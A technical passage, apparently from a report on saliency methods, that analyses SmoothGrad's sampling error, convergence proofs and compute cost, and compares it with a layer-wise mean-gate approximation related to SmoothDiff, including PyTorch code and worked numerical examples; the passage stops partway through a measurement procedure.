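A high $c$ means only that sampling error is small. A checkerboard from strided convolutions appears in both halves, so the test counts it as signal. The test also can't detect that $\sigma$ is too large. Cosine similarity gives the most weight to the largest entries. Anyone reporting the top 500 pixels should also compare the top 500 of the two halves, because a map can have the right overall pattern while the order of its brightest pixels is still mostly due to chance.

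### Why the picture settles too early

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples in saliency maps of Inception v3 at 10% noise. They may well be right about how the maps look, but for several reasons a map can stop changing visibly long before its values are accurate.

Successive averages share most of their samples. The average over 60 copies includes all 50 copies from the previous average, so the two maps would have a correlation of about 0.91 even if every gradient were pure noise with an expected value of zero. Between the averages over 50 and 100 copies, the correlation would still be 0.71. A map that barely changes as copies are added may therefore not have converged. Comparing averages over two separate halves of the samples avoids this problem because the halves have no samples in common.

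Taking absolute values also hides the remaining noise, because it gives every unimportant pixel a positive score. For a background pixel like the one in the section on running SmoothGrad, with gradient samples of standard deviation $s$, the absolute value of the average is about $0.80\,s/\sqrt n$, which is still $0.11\,s$ with 50 copies. A pixel whose true score is $0.10\,s$ shows up at $0.14\,s$ on average, hardly brighter than a pixel that should be black. Adding the absolute values of three colour channels triples the background pixel's score.

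This floor varies across the map, although it looks like the faint, even background that people are used to ignoring. It is higher where the gradient fluctuates more, so a map that is mostly noise still shows a stable large-scale pattern, which is a blurred picture of the gradient's standard deviation. More samples lower the floor by the same proportion everywhere, but rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 undoes much of that. If the gradient fluctuates most on the gazelle, the gazelle will be bright at any sample count.

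SmoothGrad-Squared settles early for a related reason. It averages squares, which are never negative, so they can't cancel. If a pixel's gradient follows a normal distribution with mean zero, 50 copies estimate its mean square to within 20%, whatever $\rho$ is. Several libraries compute this variant by default, so someone who finds that 50 samples are enough may have tested only the squared average, and the signed average needs its own test.

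The accuracy needed depends on how the map will be used. If it is only used to check whether a tumour detector relies on the tissue or on the edge of the slide, averages over large regions may be good enough at $n = 50$, provided they use signed values or the noise floor is known to be small. Ranking pixels, comparing two networks or computing a benchmark score requires a converged map, because otherwise the results will depend partly on the random draws.

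### Time and memory

Each sample takes one forward and one backward pass. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) give a gradient call the same time complexity as a forward pass in *SmoothHess*, a study of how inputs interact. A sample therefore takes about as much compute as two or three predictions. Backpropagation during training takes more because it also computes derivatives for the weights, which SmoothGrad doesn't need. Maps for 1,000 images take 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes at 50 samples per image, and 920,000 of each at 920 samples per image.

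Batching changes how long sampling takes but not the number of passes or the error. A graphics processor works on many copies in parallel, so a batch of 16 may take little longer than a single copy. Once the processor is fully occupied, time grows in proportion to $n$ again. The code in `half_test` adds up the batch's class scores before differentiating. In evaluation mode each score depends only on its own copy, so one backward call on the sum gives every copy's gradient.

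Memory use depends on the batch size rather than on $n$. The running sums are no bigger than the image, about 0.6 MB for 150,528 numbers in single precision. But the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass for every copy in the batch. The first layer of VGG-16 alone produces 64 maps of 224 × 224 values, or 13 MB per copy. A batch that doesn't fit in memory can be split into smaller ones. Switching off derivatives for the weights also saves memory, because the inputs to convolutions then don't have to be stored.

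Better hardware and batching can reduce the time per sample, but the sampling error still falls as $1/\sqrt n$. This motivates methods such as SmoothDiff, covered in the next section, which replace most of the sampling with calculation inside the network.

### Sample counts in recent studies

Most published studies fix $n$ in advance, and the SmoothGrad sample counts mentioned so far range from 20 to 100. Two more studies, from 2025, show what these counts are used for.

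Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used 50 copies with 10% noise on 224 × 224 images and a ResNet-18 to find which parts of a training image influence the prediction for a test image. They measured influence by comparing the two images' gradients with respect to the network's weights, then differentiated that score with respect to the training image. Each sample therefore needs a second derivative, which takes more computation than an ordinary SmoothGrad sample. A sample count that works for class scores also may not work for this score, because it is a different function.

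In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 copies with $\sigma = 0.1$. They studied programs that learn to play video games, and tracked how much of the saliency falls on each on-screen object, such as the ball or a paddle. Their main method was Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which redistributes the output backwards through the network by fixed rules. They checked its results with several other methods, including SmoothGrad.

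Beylier and colleagues added up the saliency of each object's pixels and averaged over 50 game frames, which should make the result much more stable than a single map. But they took absolute values before adding, so the floor that sampling error leaves in each pixel adds up too. Suppose the objects cover 5% of the frame, each of their pixels has a true score of half the sampling standard deviation $s$, and the background has a true score of zero. With 20 copies, the background would receive 87% of the total. In a version of Pong with two balls, they found that the gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method all put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. Some of SmoothGrad's share may be sampling error. Rerunning a few frames with 200 copies would show how much, since the floor would fall by a factor of about three.

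This doesn't undermine their comparisons over the course of training, which used the same frames throughout, so a constant floor would cancel out. But the floor depends on how much the gradient fluctuates, which can change as the network learns.

### What the convergence proofs promise

Agarwal and colleagues proved a guarantee for SmoothGrad. If no gradient is longer than $g_{\max}$, the error is at most $\tau$ with probability $1-\delta$ once

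$$n \ge C\left(\frac{g_{\max}}{\tau}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is a constant they leave unspecified. The number of inputs enters only through a logarithm, which sounds encouraging for images.

The printed proof has a gap. It bounds the error in each input value by $\tau/\sqrt d$ and then combines the $d$ bounds. But with the inequality it uses, reaching that accuracy for one value requires $d$ times as many samples as the theorem states. The theorem is still true, and we can prove it by treating the error as one vector. Since $V$ is at most $g_{\max}^2$, the derivation at the start of this section gives a mean squared error of at most $g_{\max}^2/n$ for any $d$. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a function of many independent draws is likely to be from its mean, then gives the probability bound and removes $d$ from the logarithm.

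The guarantee is weaker than it looks, though, because it bounds the error relative to the longest gradient and not the expected gradient, which shattering makes small. With 50 samples, the typical error is at most $0.14\,g_{\max}$. But if all gradients are about $g_{\max}$ long and $\rho = 0.01$, the expected gradient is only $0.10\,g_{\max}$ long, so the map is still mostly noise even though the bound holds.

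Agarwal and colleagues also proved a bound for C-LIME, the version of LIME whose slopes converge to the same expected gradient. C-LIME uses only the network's outputs, and the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to $d \ln d$. The bound also rises steeply as $\sigma$ becomes very small or very large.

In experiments, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converged with far fewer samples than the theory requires. The experiments used three datasets: simulated points (2 features), records of Polish companies that might go bankrupt (15 features) and online shopping sessions (11 features). The average distance between the two methods' explanations levelled off by about 100 samples. The change in the explanation after a small shift in the input levelled off by about 200 samples for SmoothGrad, and later for C-LIME.

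Less noise made both methods converge faster, in contrast to the C-LIME bound, which the researchers suspect is too pessimistic for small $\sigma$. Convergence was slower for a bankruptcy model that they had stopped training early, at 86% accuracy instead of 96%. This hints that $\rho$ may depend on training, but the evidence comes from one small network.

These results provide little evidence about image classifiers, because the networks had only two layers of 10 units each and a smooth activation, leaving hardly any depth over which gradients could shatter. A count of 100 or 200 samples is a reasonable starting point for a small table of numbers, but for a deep network with 150,528 inputs it must still pass the half-average test.

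SmoothGrad's gradients can also be reused to estimate second derivatives, at a higher price in samples. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is zero almost everywhere, and averaging it over noisy copies gives zero. The smoothed model does have a useful Hessian, which shows how pairs of inputs interact. Torop and colleagues extended Stein's identity to show that this Hessian equals

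$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\epsilon\,\nabla f(x+\epsilon)^\top\big].$$

Estimating the Hessian uses the same gradients as SmoothGrad, so it also gives the SmoothGrad map with almost no extra computation. Estimating the Hessian after running SmoothGrad takes on the order of $nd^2$ extra operations. The Hessian has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 23 billion for a 224 × 224 image, which take up 91 GB in single precision.

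By their theorem, an error of $\tau$ needs on the order of $d/\tau^2$ samples, where the error is the largest amount by which the matrix can be wrong in any direction. The constants depend on the network and the noise, so the theorem gives the scaling but no usable number for a particular case. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet size multiplies $d$ by 49. SmoothGrad's absolute error, by contrast, doesn't depend on $d$ for gradients of a given length.

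The reuse can be worth it when $d$ is modest. In a test on CIFAR-10, Torop and colleagues used the smoothed gradient to predict how a class score changes within a radius of 0.25 around an image, and got a mean squared error of 0.013. Adding the smoothed Hessian reduced the error to 0.00098.

### Choosing the draws more cleverly

Independent random draws leave gaps and clumps. Statisticians have long used draws that depend on one another to get the same accuracy from fewer samples, and two such methods can be added to SmoothGrad by changing only a few lines of code.

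Antithetic sampling uses each noise vector twice, as $x + \epsilon$ and $x - \epsilon$. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the deviations of the two gradients in a pair. The variance of the average is then $1 + \kappa$ times what it would be with the same number of independent copies. Everything depends on the sign of $\kappa$:

- For the single ReLU at $x = 0.1$, at least one of the two gates is always open, and $\kappa = -0.45$. With 50 copies, the standard error falls from 0.065 to 0.049. Right at the kink, exactly one gate is open in each pair, so a single pair gives the exact answer.
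- For pixel $b$ in the two-pixel example, the gradient is $20\cos(20\epsilon)$, which has the same value for $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. The second copy in each pair is useless, and the standard error with 50 copies rises from 2.0 to 2.8.

Quasi-random sampling spreads the draws evenly. Latin hypercube sampling, one version of it, divides the distribution of each input value into $n$ equally likely intervals, draws once from each, and combines the intervals of different inputs at random. For a ReLU with one input, 50 Latin hypercube draws give a standard error of 0.010, compared with 0.065 for 50 independent draws. Independent sampling would need about 2,200 draws to reach the same error.

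*Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2024) compared up to 24 combinations of such techniques on tasks that included sorting, finding shortest paths and recovering a camera's position from a rendered teapot. In one experiment, a network learned to read numbers from images of digits, given only the correct order of five images. The table shows how often the network got the whole order right after training with Gaussian smoothing.

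| Samples | Independent draws | Best sampling strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| about 1,000 | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| about 32,000 | 84.2% | 84.4% |

The gains are modest and depend on the noise distribution. With Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often than Gaussian noise, the selected strategy did worse than independent draws at 256 samples (55.6% against 68.1%). Quasi-random draws usually gave the lowest variance. Antithetic pairs improved ordinary random sampling in some settings but made results worse when combined with quasi-random draws.

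Petersen and colleagues worked with functions that have no useful gradient, so they used function values, as in the form of Stein's identity with $\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)$. In that form, a large constant in the output adds noise to every sample. Antithetic pairs cancel the constant, which explains part of their benefit. SmoothGrad doesn't get that part of the benefit because a gradient contains no such constant, so the measurements by Petersen and colleagues don't apply to it.

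High dimensions are another obstacle. The most effective method in their tests divides the input space into a grid with $k$ intervals per input and draws once from each cell, which takes $k^d$ samples for $d$ inputs. With five inputs and $k = 4$, that is 1,024 samples. For an image with 150,528 inputs, even $k = 2$ gives a number with more than 45,000 digits. They quote a theoretical variance proportional to $1/n^{1+2/d}$ for the grid method. (They give $1/\sqrt n$ for independent draws, but that is the rate of the standard error; the variance falls as $1/n$.) The grid's advantage over independent draws is therefore a factor of $n^{2/d}$, which is 16 for five inputs and 1,024 samples. For an image and 50 samples, it would be 1.00005, if such a grid were possible.

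Latin hypercube sampling works with any $n$, but it spreads out each pixel's values separately, while a gate in a network depends on a combination of pixels. If a ReLU receives the sum of many pixels, with the same threshold and noise as before, 50 draws reduce the standard error only to 0.042, compared with 0.010 for a single input.

Depth weakens both methods further. Suppose, for simplicity, that a path passes through ten independent gates, each open half the time, so that its gradient is nonzero only when all ten are open. Antithetic pairs reduce the variance of the average gradient along this path by 0.1%, and Latin hypercube sampling by 0.6%, compared with 100% and 64% for a single gate. Both methods work well when the gradient responds roughly linearly to the noise, which it does not do in a network with shattered gradients. The two images in an antithetic pair are also 116 apart at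 15% noise, further than two independent copies, so their gradients may be almost unrelated. In that case $\kappa$ is near zero, and pairing has almost no effect.

Antithetic pairs are still worth a quick try, particularly for shallow networks and low noise, because they need no extra computation. The half-average test can compare them with independent draws, as long as both members of each pair go into the same half. If $c$ is no higher with pairs over several images at the same $n$, they don't help for that network and noise level.

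## How SmoothDiff computes the expected gradient layer by layer

SmoothDiff averages inside the network, whereas antithetic pairs and quasi-random draws only change which noisy copies are averaged and still need a full gradient for each one. Hill and colleagues, who presented SmoothDiff at NeurIPS in 2025, use automatic differentiation to split the expected gradient into the expected Jacobians of separate parts of the network. They average only the non-linearities, because those make the gradients shatter. In their abstract, they claim a speedup of over 100 times.

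The abstract gives no formula for the decomposition. The most direct decomposition replaces each layer's Jacobian with its average over the noise, then applies the chain rule once. In a ReLU network, this means replacing each gate with the probability that it is open, which gives what this report calls the mean-gate map. This map equals the expected gradient in a network with one hidden layer but only approximates it in a deeper one. The calculations below apply to the mean-gate map, which SmoothDiff itself may refine.

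### Averaging gates instead of gradients

In the product of matrices that gives a plain ReLU network's gradient, the weight matrices $W_l$ are the same for every noisy copy. Only the diagonal matrices $D_l$, which hold the gates, change with the noise. Each gate is 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that it is open. Write $\bar D_l$ for the diagonal matrix of these probabilities. The mean-gate map is then

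$$\tilde G(x)^\top = w^\top \bar D_L\, W_L \cdots \bar D_1\, W_1.$$

Storing the averages takes little memory because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so each unit needs only one number. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU units, so its averages take up 54 MB in single precision.

Automatic differentiation makes the replacement easy. The software has a backward rule for every operation in the network, and the rule for a ReLU multiplies the incoming gradient by the gate. Replacing the gate with the probability leaves the rest of the backward pass unchanged, including the convolutions, so the checkerboard that Herdt and colleagues traced to strided convolutions remains.

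### Why one hidden layer is exact

For a network with one hidden layer, the score is $f(x) = \sum_j w_j \max(0, a_j(x))$, where $a_j(x) = W_j \cdot x + b_j$ is the pre-activation of unit $j$, the value that enters its ReLU. Each unit adds $w_j W_j$ to the gradient if its pre-activation is positive and nothing otherwise.

Noise on the input turns the pre-activation into a normally distributed number with mean $a_j(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|W_j\|$. The gate is open with probability $\Phi\big(a_j(x)/(\sigma\|W_j\|)\big)$, so the expected gradient is

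$$G_\sigma(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_j(x)}{\sigma\|W_j\|}\right) W_j.$$

For example, a unit might have input weights 3 and 4, output weight 1 and a pre-activation of 0.5 on the clean input. The weight vector has length 5, so noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ moves the pre-activation with a standard deviation of 1. The gate is then open in 69% of noisy copies, so we can calculate without sampling that the unit contributes on average 2.07 to the first input's score and 2.77 to the second's.

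The units of a hidden layer can be strongly correlated, since they all receive the same noise. The formula is still exact for any number of inputs and units, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. It also holds for the first layer's gates in a deeper network. *Network Moments* derives exact expressions for the mean and variance of the output of a network with one hidden layer under arbitrary Gaussian input. Differentiating the mean with respect to the centre of the noise also gives the expected gradient.

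### Two layers and the missing covariance

With two hidden layers, the gradient contains a product of two random matrices. For any two random numbers,

$$\mathbb E[AB] = \mathbb E[A]\,\mathbb E[B] + \operatorname{Cov}(A, B),$$

and the mean-gate map leaves out the covariance. The smallest example has one unit in each layer:

$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x) - 0.5\big).$$

Let $x = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, so that the noisy input is just $\epsilon$.

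1. The first gate is open when $\epsilon > 0$, which has probability 0.50.
2. The second gate is open when $\max(0, \epsilon) > 0.5$, that is, when $\epsilon > 0.5$. This has probability 0.31.
3. Whenever the second gate is open, the first is open too. The gradient is therefore 1 with probability 0.31 and 0 otherwise, and the expected gradient is 0.31.
4. Multiplying the two probabilities gives $0.50 \times 0.31 = 0.15$.

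The mean-gate map is too small by a factor of two, although both probabilities are exact. If the first unit inhibits the second instead, as in $\max(0,\ 0.5 - \max(0, x))$, the map is too large in magnitude. Both gates are then open only for $\epsilon$ between 0 and 0.5, so the expected gradient is −0.19, while the product gives −0.35.

For a whole network, averaging the sum over paths from the first section gives

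$$G_\sigma = \sum_{\text{paths}} (\text{product of weights}) \times P(\text{all gates on the path are open}).$$

The mean-gate map uses the same sum but replaces each path's joint probability with the product of its gates' separate probabilities, so its error comes only from dependence between gates on the same path. In a plain network, each path passes through only one unit per layer, so the correlation between two gates in the same layer doesn't enter the formula directly.

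If every path were too small by the same factor, the map would only be fainter, and rescaling would hide that. But the factor varies. Suppose that the score is

$$f(a, b) = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, a) - 0.5\big) + 0.2\,b.$$

At $a = b = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$, the exact scores are 0.31 for $a$ and 0.20 for $b$. The mean-gate map gives 0.15 and 0.20, so it ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. With $-0.25\,a$ in place of $0.2\,b$, it also gets the sign of the score for $a$ wrong, giving −0.10 when the exact score is 0.06.

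*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a signed SmoothGrad average inherits axioms from the smoothed model because it is that model's gradient. The mean-gate map loses this property because it is generally not the gradient of any function. If it were, the score for $a$ would change with $b$ at the same rate as the score for $b$ changes with $a$. For $\max\big(0,\ \max(0,a) + \max(0,b) - 5\big)$ at $a = 5$, $b = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the two rates are 0.14 and 0.17.

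### How width and depth affect the bias

The example has one unit per layer, so the first gate completely determines the second. In a wide layer, each unit has less influence. Suppose that 200 first-layer units have independent pre-activations with mean zero and feed one unit in the next layer through weights of equal size, half of them positive. If one of the 200 gates is known to be open, the probability that the next gate is open changes by only about 2 percentage points. The joint probability that both are open is about 4% above or below the product of their separate probabilities, depending on the sign of the weight. With 2,000 units, the difference is about 1%.

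Width helps only if the units respond to different things. If all 200 units were identical, each with an output weight of 1/200, the network would compute the same function as the single-unit example and have the same error. Real networks fall between these cases. Neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer receive input from overlapping patches, and several filters may respond to the same edge, so the noise raises or lowers the activations of many units in a layer together.

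Small dependences can also accumulate with depth. If two pre-activations are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $r$, both are positive with probability $\tfrac14 + \arcsin(r)/2\pi$. The last column of the table extends this to a path of 24 layers, assuming each gate depends directly only on the one before it.

| Correlation between successive pre-activations | Both gates open | Product of probabilities | Exact value ÷ product, 24 layers |
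|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.298 | 0.250 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 750 |

These factors apply to a single path, and a saliency map sums an enormous number of paths with positive and negative weights. Part of the error may cancel in the sum, and part may be a common factor that disappears when the map is rescaled. The table can't predict the error for ResNet50, but it shows that the approximation can be inaccurate in a deep network even when successive layers are only weakly dependent.

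Physicists call this simplification a mean-field approximation. It replaces each random component with its average, and the other components then interact with that average. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes two ways to differentiate simulation programs that contain $k$ random discrete events without going through all $2^k - 1$ combinations of events. The first keeps one randomly chosen alternative for each event, which gives an unbiased but possibly very noisy estimate. The second replaces each random jump with its conditional mean, which reduces the variance and amounts to a mean-field correction. SmoothGrad resembles the first method, and the mean-gate map resembles the second.

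### A fixed bias against a shrinking error

Averaging more noisy copies can make SmoothGrad's error arbitrarily small, but the mean-gate map has a fixed bias because it omits the covariance. The two typical errors are equal when $V/n$, SmoothGrad's mean squared sampling error, equals the square of that bias.

In the two-layer example, one gradient sample has variance $0.31 \times 0.69 = 0.21$, and the mean-gate calculation has a bias of 0.15. SmoothGrad needs only nine noisy copies to be as accurate as the mean-gate calculation. With 50 copies, its standard error is 0.065, less than half that bias.

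For a whole map with shattered gradients, the comparison can come out the other way. Let $\beta$ be the length of the bias divided by the length of the expected gradient, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between gradients at two noisy copies, as in the previous section. SmoothGrad then needs

$$n = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,\beta^2}$$

samples to match the mean-gate map. (For this comparison, the gate probabilities are exact and cost nothing.)

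| $\rho$ | Bias of 10% | Bias of 20% | Bias of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 225 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4,000 |

At $\rho = 0.01$, an average over 50 copies has an error 1.4 times as long as the expected gradient. A deterministic map whose error is as long as the expected gradient would still be closer. So the case for averaging gates is strongest where gradients shatter badly, provided the bias doesn't grow with the shattering. It may well grow, since depth contributes to both, and an elementary calculation can't determine which grows faster.

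Agarwal and colleagues could guarantee any accuracy for SmoothGrad with enough samples, but no such guarantee is possible for the mean-gate map in networks with more than one hidden layer. The half-average test from the previous section doesn't detect the map's bias, because two mean-gate maps from separate noise draws can agree almost perfectly while sharing the same error.

### Estimating the probability that a gate is open

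The exact formula for a gate's probability works only in the first layer. Deeper pre-activations are sums of ReLU outputs, which aren't normally distributed, and their means and variances depend on all the layers below. Hill and colleagues don't specify in their abstract how SmoothDiff estimates its expected Jacobians. It could do so in two obvious ways, which require quite different amounts of computation.

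The first option is to calculate the gate probabilities, and a common simplification is to treat every pre-activation as normally distributed. In the two-layer example, the second pre-activation is −0.5 on the clean input, but the noise raises its mean to −0.10 because the first ReLU passes only positive values. The true probability that the gate is open is 0.31. A normal distribution with the pre-activation's standard deviation of 0.58 gives 0.20 if centered on the clean value and 0.43 if centered on the correct mean. This error adds to the error from multiplying the gate probabilities. The estimate should improve in wide layers, where each pre-activation sums many weakly dependent terms and is therefore closer to normal.

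More careful calculations track how units vary together. Cipo, a contestant in the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge, estimates the mean activations of a ReLU network with 32 layers of 256 units without running sampled inputs through it. The estimator carries a mean, a covariance and a structured third cumulant (a measure of skewness) from layer to layer. The contest is about activations, but the gate probabilities depend on the same distributions.

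The other way is to sample the gates. We pass $m$ noisy copies of the input forward through the network and record how often each gate is open. We then run one ordinary forward pass and one backward pass that uses the recorded frequencies. This takes $m + 1$ forward passes and one backward pass, compared with $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes for SmoothGrad.

```python
class SoftGate(torch.autograd.Function):
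    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, a, gate):
        ctx.save_for_backward(gate)
        return a.clamp(min=0)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad):
        gate, = ctx.saved_tensors
        return grad * gate, None

class MeanGateReLU(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.total, self.count, self.record = 0.0, 0, False

    def forward(self, a):
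        if self.record:
            self.total = self.total + (a > 0).float().sum(0, keepdim=True)
            self.count += a.shape[0]
            return a.clamp(min=0)
        return SoftGate.apply(a, self.total / self.count)

def mean_gate_map(model, x, c, sigma, m, batch):
    units = [u for u in model.modules() if isinstance(u, MeanGateReLU)]
    for u in units:
        u.total, u.count, u.record = 0.0, 0, True
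    with torch.no_grad():
        left = m
        while left > 0:
            k = min(batch, left)
            noise = torch.randn(k, *x.shape[1:], device=x.device)
            model(x + sigma * noise)
            left -= k
    for u in units:
        u.record = False
    z = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(model(z)[0, c], z)
    return g
```

This is a plain implementation of the mean-gate map for ReLU networks, not Hill and colleagues' code. Every ReLU in the model has to be replaced by its own `MeanGateReLU`. Many ResNet implementations reuse a single ReLU module within a block, which would mix up the gates of different layers.

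With one hidden layer, sampling the gates is no more accurate than SmoothGrad and saves only backward passes. Averaging the gates and then multiplying by the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the gradients over the same noisy copies of the input.

In deeper networks, averaging the sampled gates layer by layer can be much more accurate than SmoothGrad with the same number of copies. The product of $L$ averaged matrices is an average over all $m^L$ ways of choosing which of the $m$ copies supplies each layer's gates. For example, suppose a path passes through ten independent gates, each open half the time. All ten are open in about one copy in 1,000, so with 50 copies, SmoothGrad's estimate for this path has a standard error 4.5 times as large as the value it estimates. The product of the ten gate frequencies from the same 50 copies has a standard error of 0.47 times the value.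 SmoothGrad would need about 4,700 copies to match that.

This calculation may explain how a method of this kind can save a factor of around 100. But it assumes independent gates, which is also the condition under which the mean-gate map has no bias. In a real network, most of the $m^L$ combinations mix gates from different copies and describe a state that no single noisy image produces. As $m$ grows, the estimate varies less, but its mean moves away from the expected gradient. For two layers, the mean is the product of the probabilities plus the covariance divided by $m$. In the two-layer example, this is 0.31 with one copy, 0.17 with ten and 0.156 with 100.

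### Other kinds of layer

Hill and colleagues don't go through the types of layer in their abstract, but how much difficulty each type causes follows from its Jacobian.

**Smooth activations.** For activations such as GELU and SiLU, the expected derivative takes the place of the expected gate. MobileNetV4, which Myana and colleagues include in their evaluation, mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks and would need both. For a GELU whose pre-activation is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

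$$\Phi(t) + \frac{\mu}{(1+s^2)^{3/2}}\,\varphi(t), \qquad t = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ this is 0.70, nearly the same as the 0.69 for a ReLU. The derivative at the clean input is 0.87. Smooth activations don't remove the covariance between layers, so the approximation has the same weakness as before.

In evaluation mode, batch normalization scales and shifts each channel by stored numbers, so it is linear and needs no averaging. Layer normalization, which transformers use, computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input, so its Jacobian changes with the noise and each output channel depends on every input channel.

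A skip connection makes a residual block's Jacobian the identity plus the Jacobian of the added part, so only the added part needs averaging. It also reduces the approximation's bias, because many paths then pass through fewer gates. The worst case for the approximation is a chain of ten units whose gates all open and close together, each open with probability one half.

| Ten layers, all gates open or closed together | Expected gradient | Mean-gate result | Ratio |
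|---|---|---|---|
| $x \mapsto \max(0, x)$ | 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 |
| $x \mapsto x + \max(0, x)$ | 512.5 | 57.7 | 8.9 |
| $x \mapsto x + 0.1\max(0, x)$ | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.10 |

The factor of 0.1 in the last row is the scaling constant $\beta$ that kept gradients correlated in the resnets of Balduzzi and colleagues. So the mean-gate map may also be better suited to architectures whose gradients shatter little, although it is less needed there. Common ResNets apply another ReLU after the addition, and every path passes through it.

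Max pooling sends each output's gradient entirely to the input position with the largest value, so the expected Jacobian contains the probability that each position has the largest value. If one of two values is larger on average by one standard deviation of the noise in their difference, it receives 84% of the expected gradient and the other receives 16%.

Max pooling often directly follows a ReLU, as in VGG-16, so a path passes through two dependent switches. Suppose four units have independent pre-activations with mean zero and equal variance, and the pooling layer selects the largest ReLU output. It selects a given unit with a positive output in 23% of copies. Multiplying the unit's 50% chance of being open by its 25% chance of being selected gives 12.5%, about half the correct value. We can avoid this error by treating the ReLU and the pooling as one operation and recording how often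 each unit is selected with a positive output.

In principle, the same remedy works for any group of layers, since averaging the Jacobian of the whole group keeps the covariances within the group. But the group's Jacobian is no longer diagonal, and it becomes too large to store as the group grows.

The full Jacobian of an attention layer is too large to average in practice, so any practical method has to average smaller pieces. ViT-Base, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, represents an image as 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, so the Jacobian of one attention layer has 23 billion entries and would fill about 92 GB. A token's output is a weighted sum of value vectors from all tokens, and the weights also depend on the tokens. Changing a token therefore affects the output in two ways. It changes the token's value vector, which is multiplied by one attention weight, and averaging that weight is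 straightforward. It also changes the attention weights, and the derivative for this effect multiplies attention weights by queries or keys and by value vectors. All of these vary with the noise, so averaging them separately omits their covariances, even within a single layer.

### Tests of softened gates

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) describe a closely related method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* and report benchmark results for several architectures. They leave the forward pass unchanged and soften the hard gates in the backward pass. They arrive at the same formula for a ReLU, $\Phi(Z/\sigma)$, where $Z$ is the pre-activation on the clean image and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pre-activation itself. They note that multiplying such gates approximates the average only if pre-activations are locally independent of one another. They consider independence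 less plausible for attention and layer normalization, so they keep the network's original gates there.

The soft pullback is meant to average over nearby inputs from the data distribution, and a temperature controls its softness. The mean-gate map instead averages over the noise added to the image, and that noise determines how soft every gate is. The soft pullback therefore doesn't estimate SmoothGrad's expected gradient for any particular noise level. It also doesn't differentiate through attention weights or smooth gates, so on transformers it differs from the gradient even without softening.

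They tested the replacement on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer with a finer spatial grid than ViT. For each network, they substituted pullbacks for gradients in four procedures: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad and a procedure that repeatedly moves the image a short way along the gradient. Pullbacks did better than gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons on five measures of faithfulness, stability and localization. Methods based on pullbacks also had the best average in 13 of the 15 combinations of network and measure when compared with other established attribution methods as well.

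For ResNet50 and VGG11, the unsoftened pullback equals the gradient, so any difference between the softened pullback and the gradient comes from the softening. The results suggest that replacing hard gates with probabilities usually produces maps that score at least as well. But Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the maps on benchmarks, not against a converged SmoothGrad average. A map can score well without approximating the expected gradient, so the experiments support softened gates as an explanation method but don't show that the independence assumption holds.

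### What the speedup compares

In the SmoothDiff abstract, Hill and colleagues report "excellent speed and performance" in "a number of experiments and benchmarks". They name no network or dataset there, and the only figure they give is a speedup of over two orders of magnitude. They present the speedup as the solution to a trade-off in which more samples increase precision but require more computation. This suggests a comparison at equal precision, but they don't define the comparison in the abstract, and the claim would mean something different under each of the following readings.

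- **Equal sample count.** If both methods use 50 noisy copies and SmoothDiff needs only forward passes for them, it saves 49 of 50 backward passes. One gradient costs about as much as two or three predictions, so the saving is at most a factor of about three. A factor of 100 can't come from this.
- **Equal error.** SmoothGrad may need thousands of copies to get as close to the expected gradient as one SmoothDiff map. The speedup then depends on the chosen error. If SmoothDiff has a bias, it never reaches errors below that bias, and SmoothGrad wins there at any price.
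- **Equal benchmark score.** The two methods might score equally well in a test of faithfulness, such as deleting the highest-scoring pixels. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that SmoothDiff had computed the same quantity faster.

A SmoothDiff map needs at least one forward and one backward pass, the same computation as one SmoothGrad sample. SmoothDiff can therefore reduce computation by at most a factor of $n$ compared with SmoothGrad with $n$ copies. A reduction by a factor of more than 100 requires a comparison with more than 100 copies, and most users run 20 to 50. For someone who uses 50 copies, computation can fall by a factor of 50 at most, and any further advantage would have to come from better accuracy.

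Anyone with a trained network can measure the speedup at equal error:

1. Run `half_test` with a few hundred copies. It returns the SmoothGrad average $\hat M$ and the similarity $c$ between its halves.
2. Compute the deterministic or mean-gate map $\tilde G$ with separate noise draws, and take its cosine similarity to $\hat M$.
3. Part of the disagreement is SmoothGrad's own sampling error. Correct for it by dividing:

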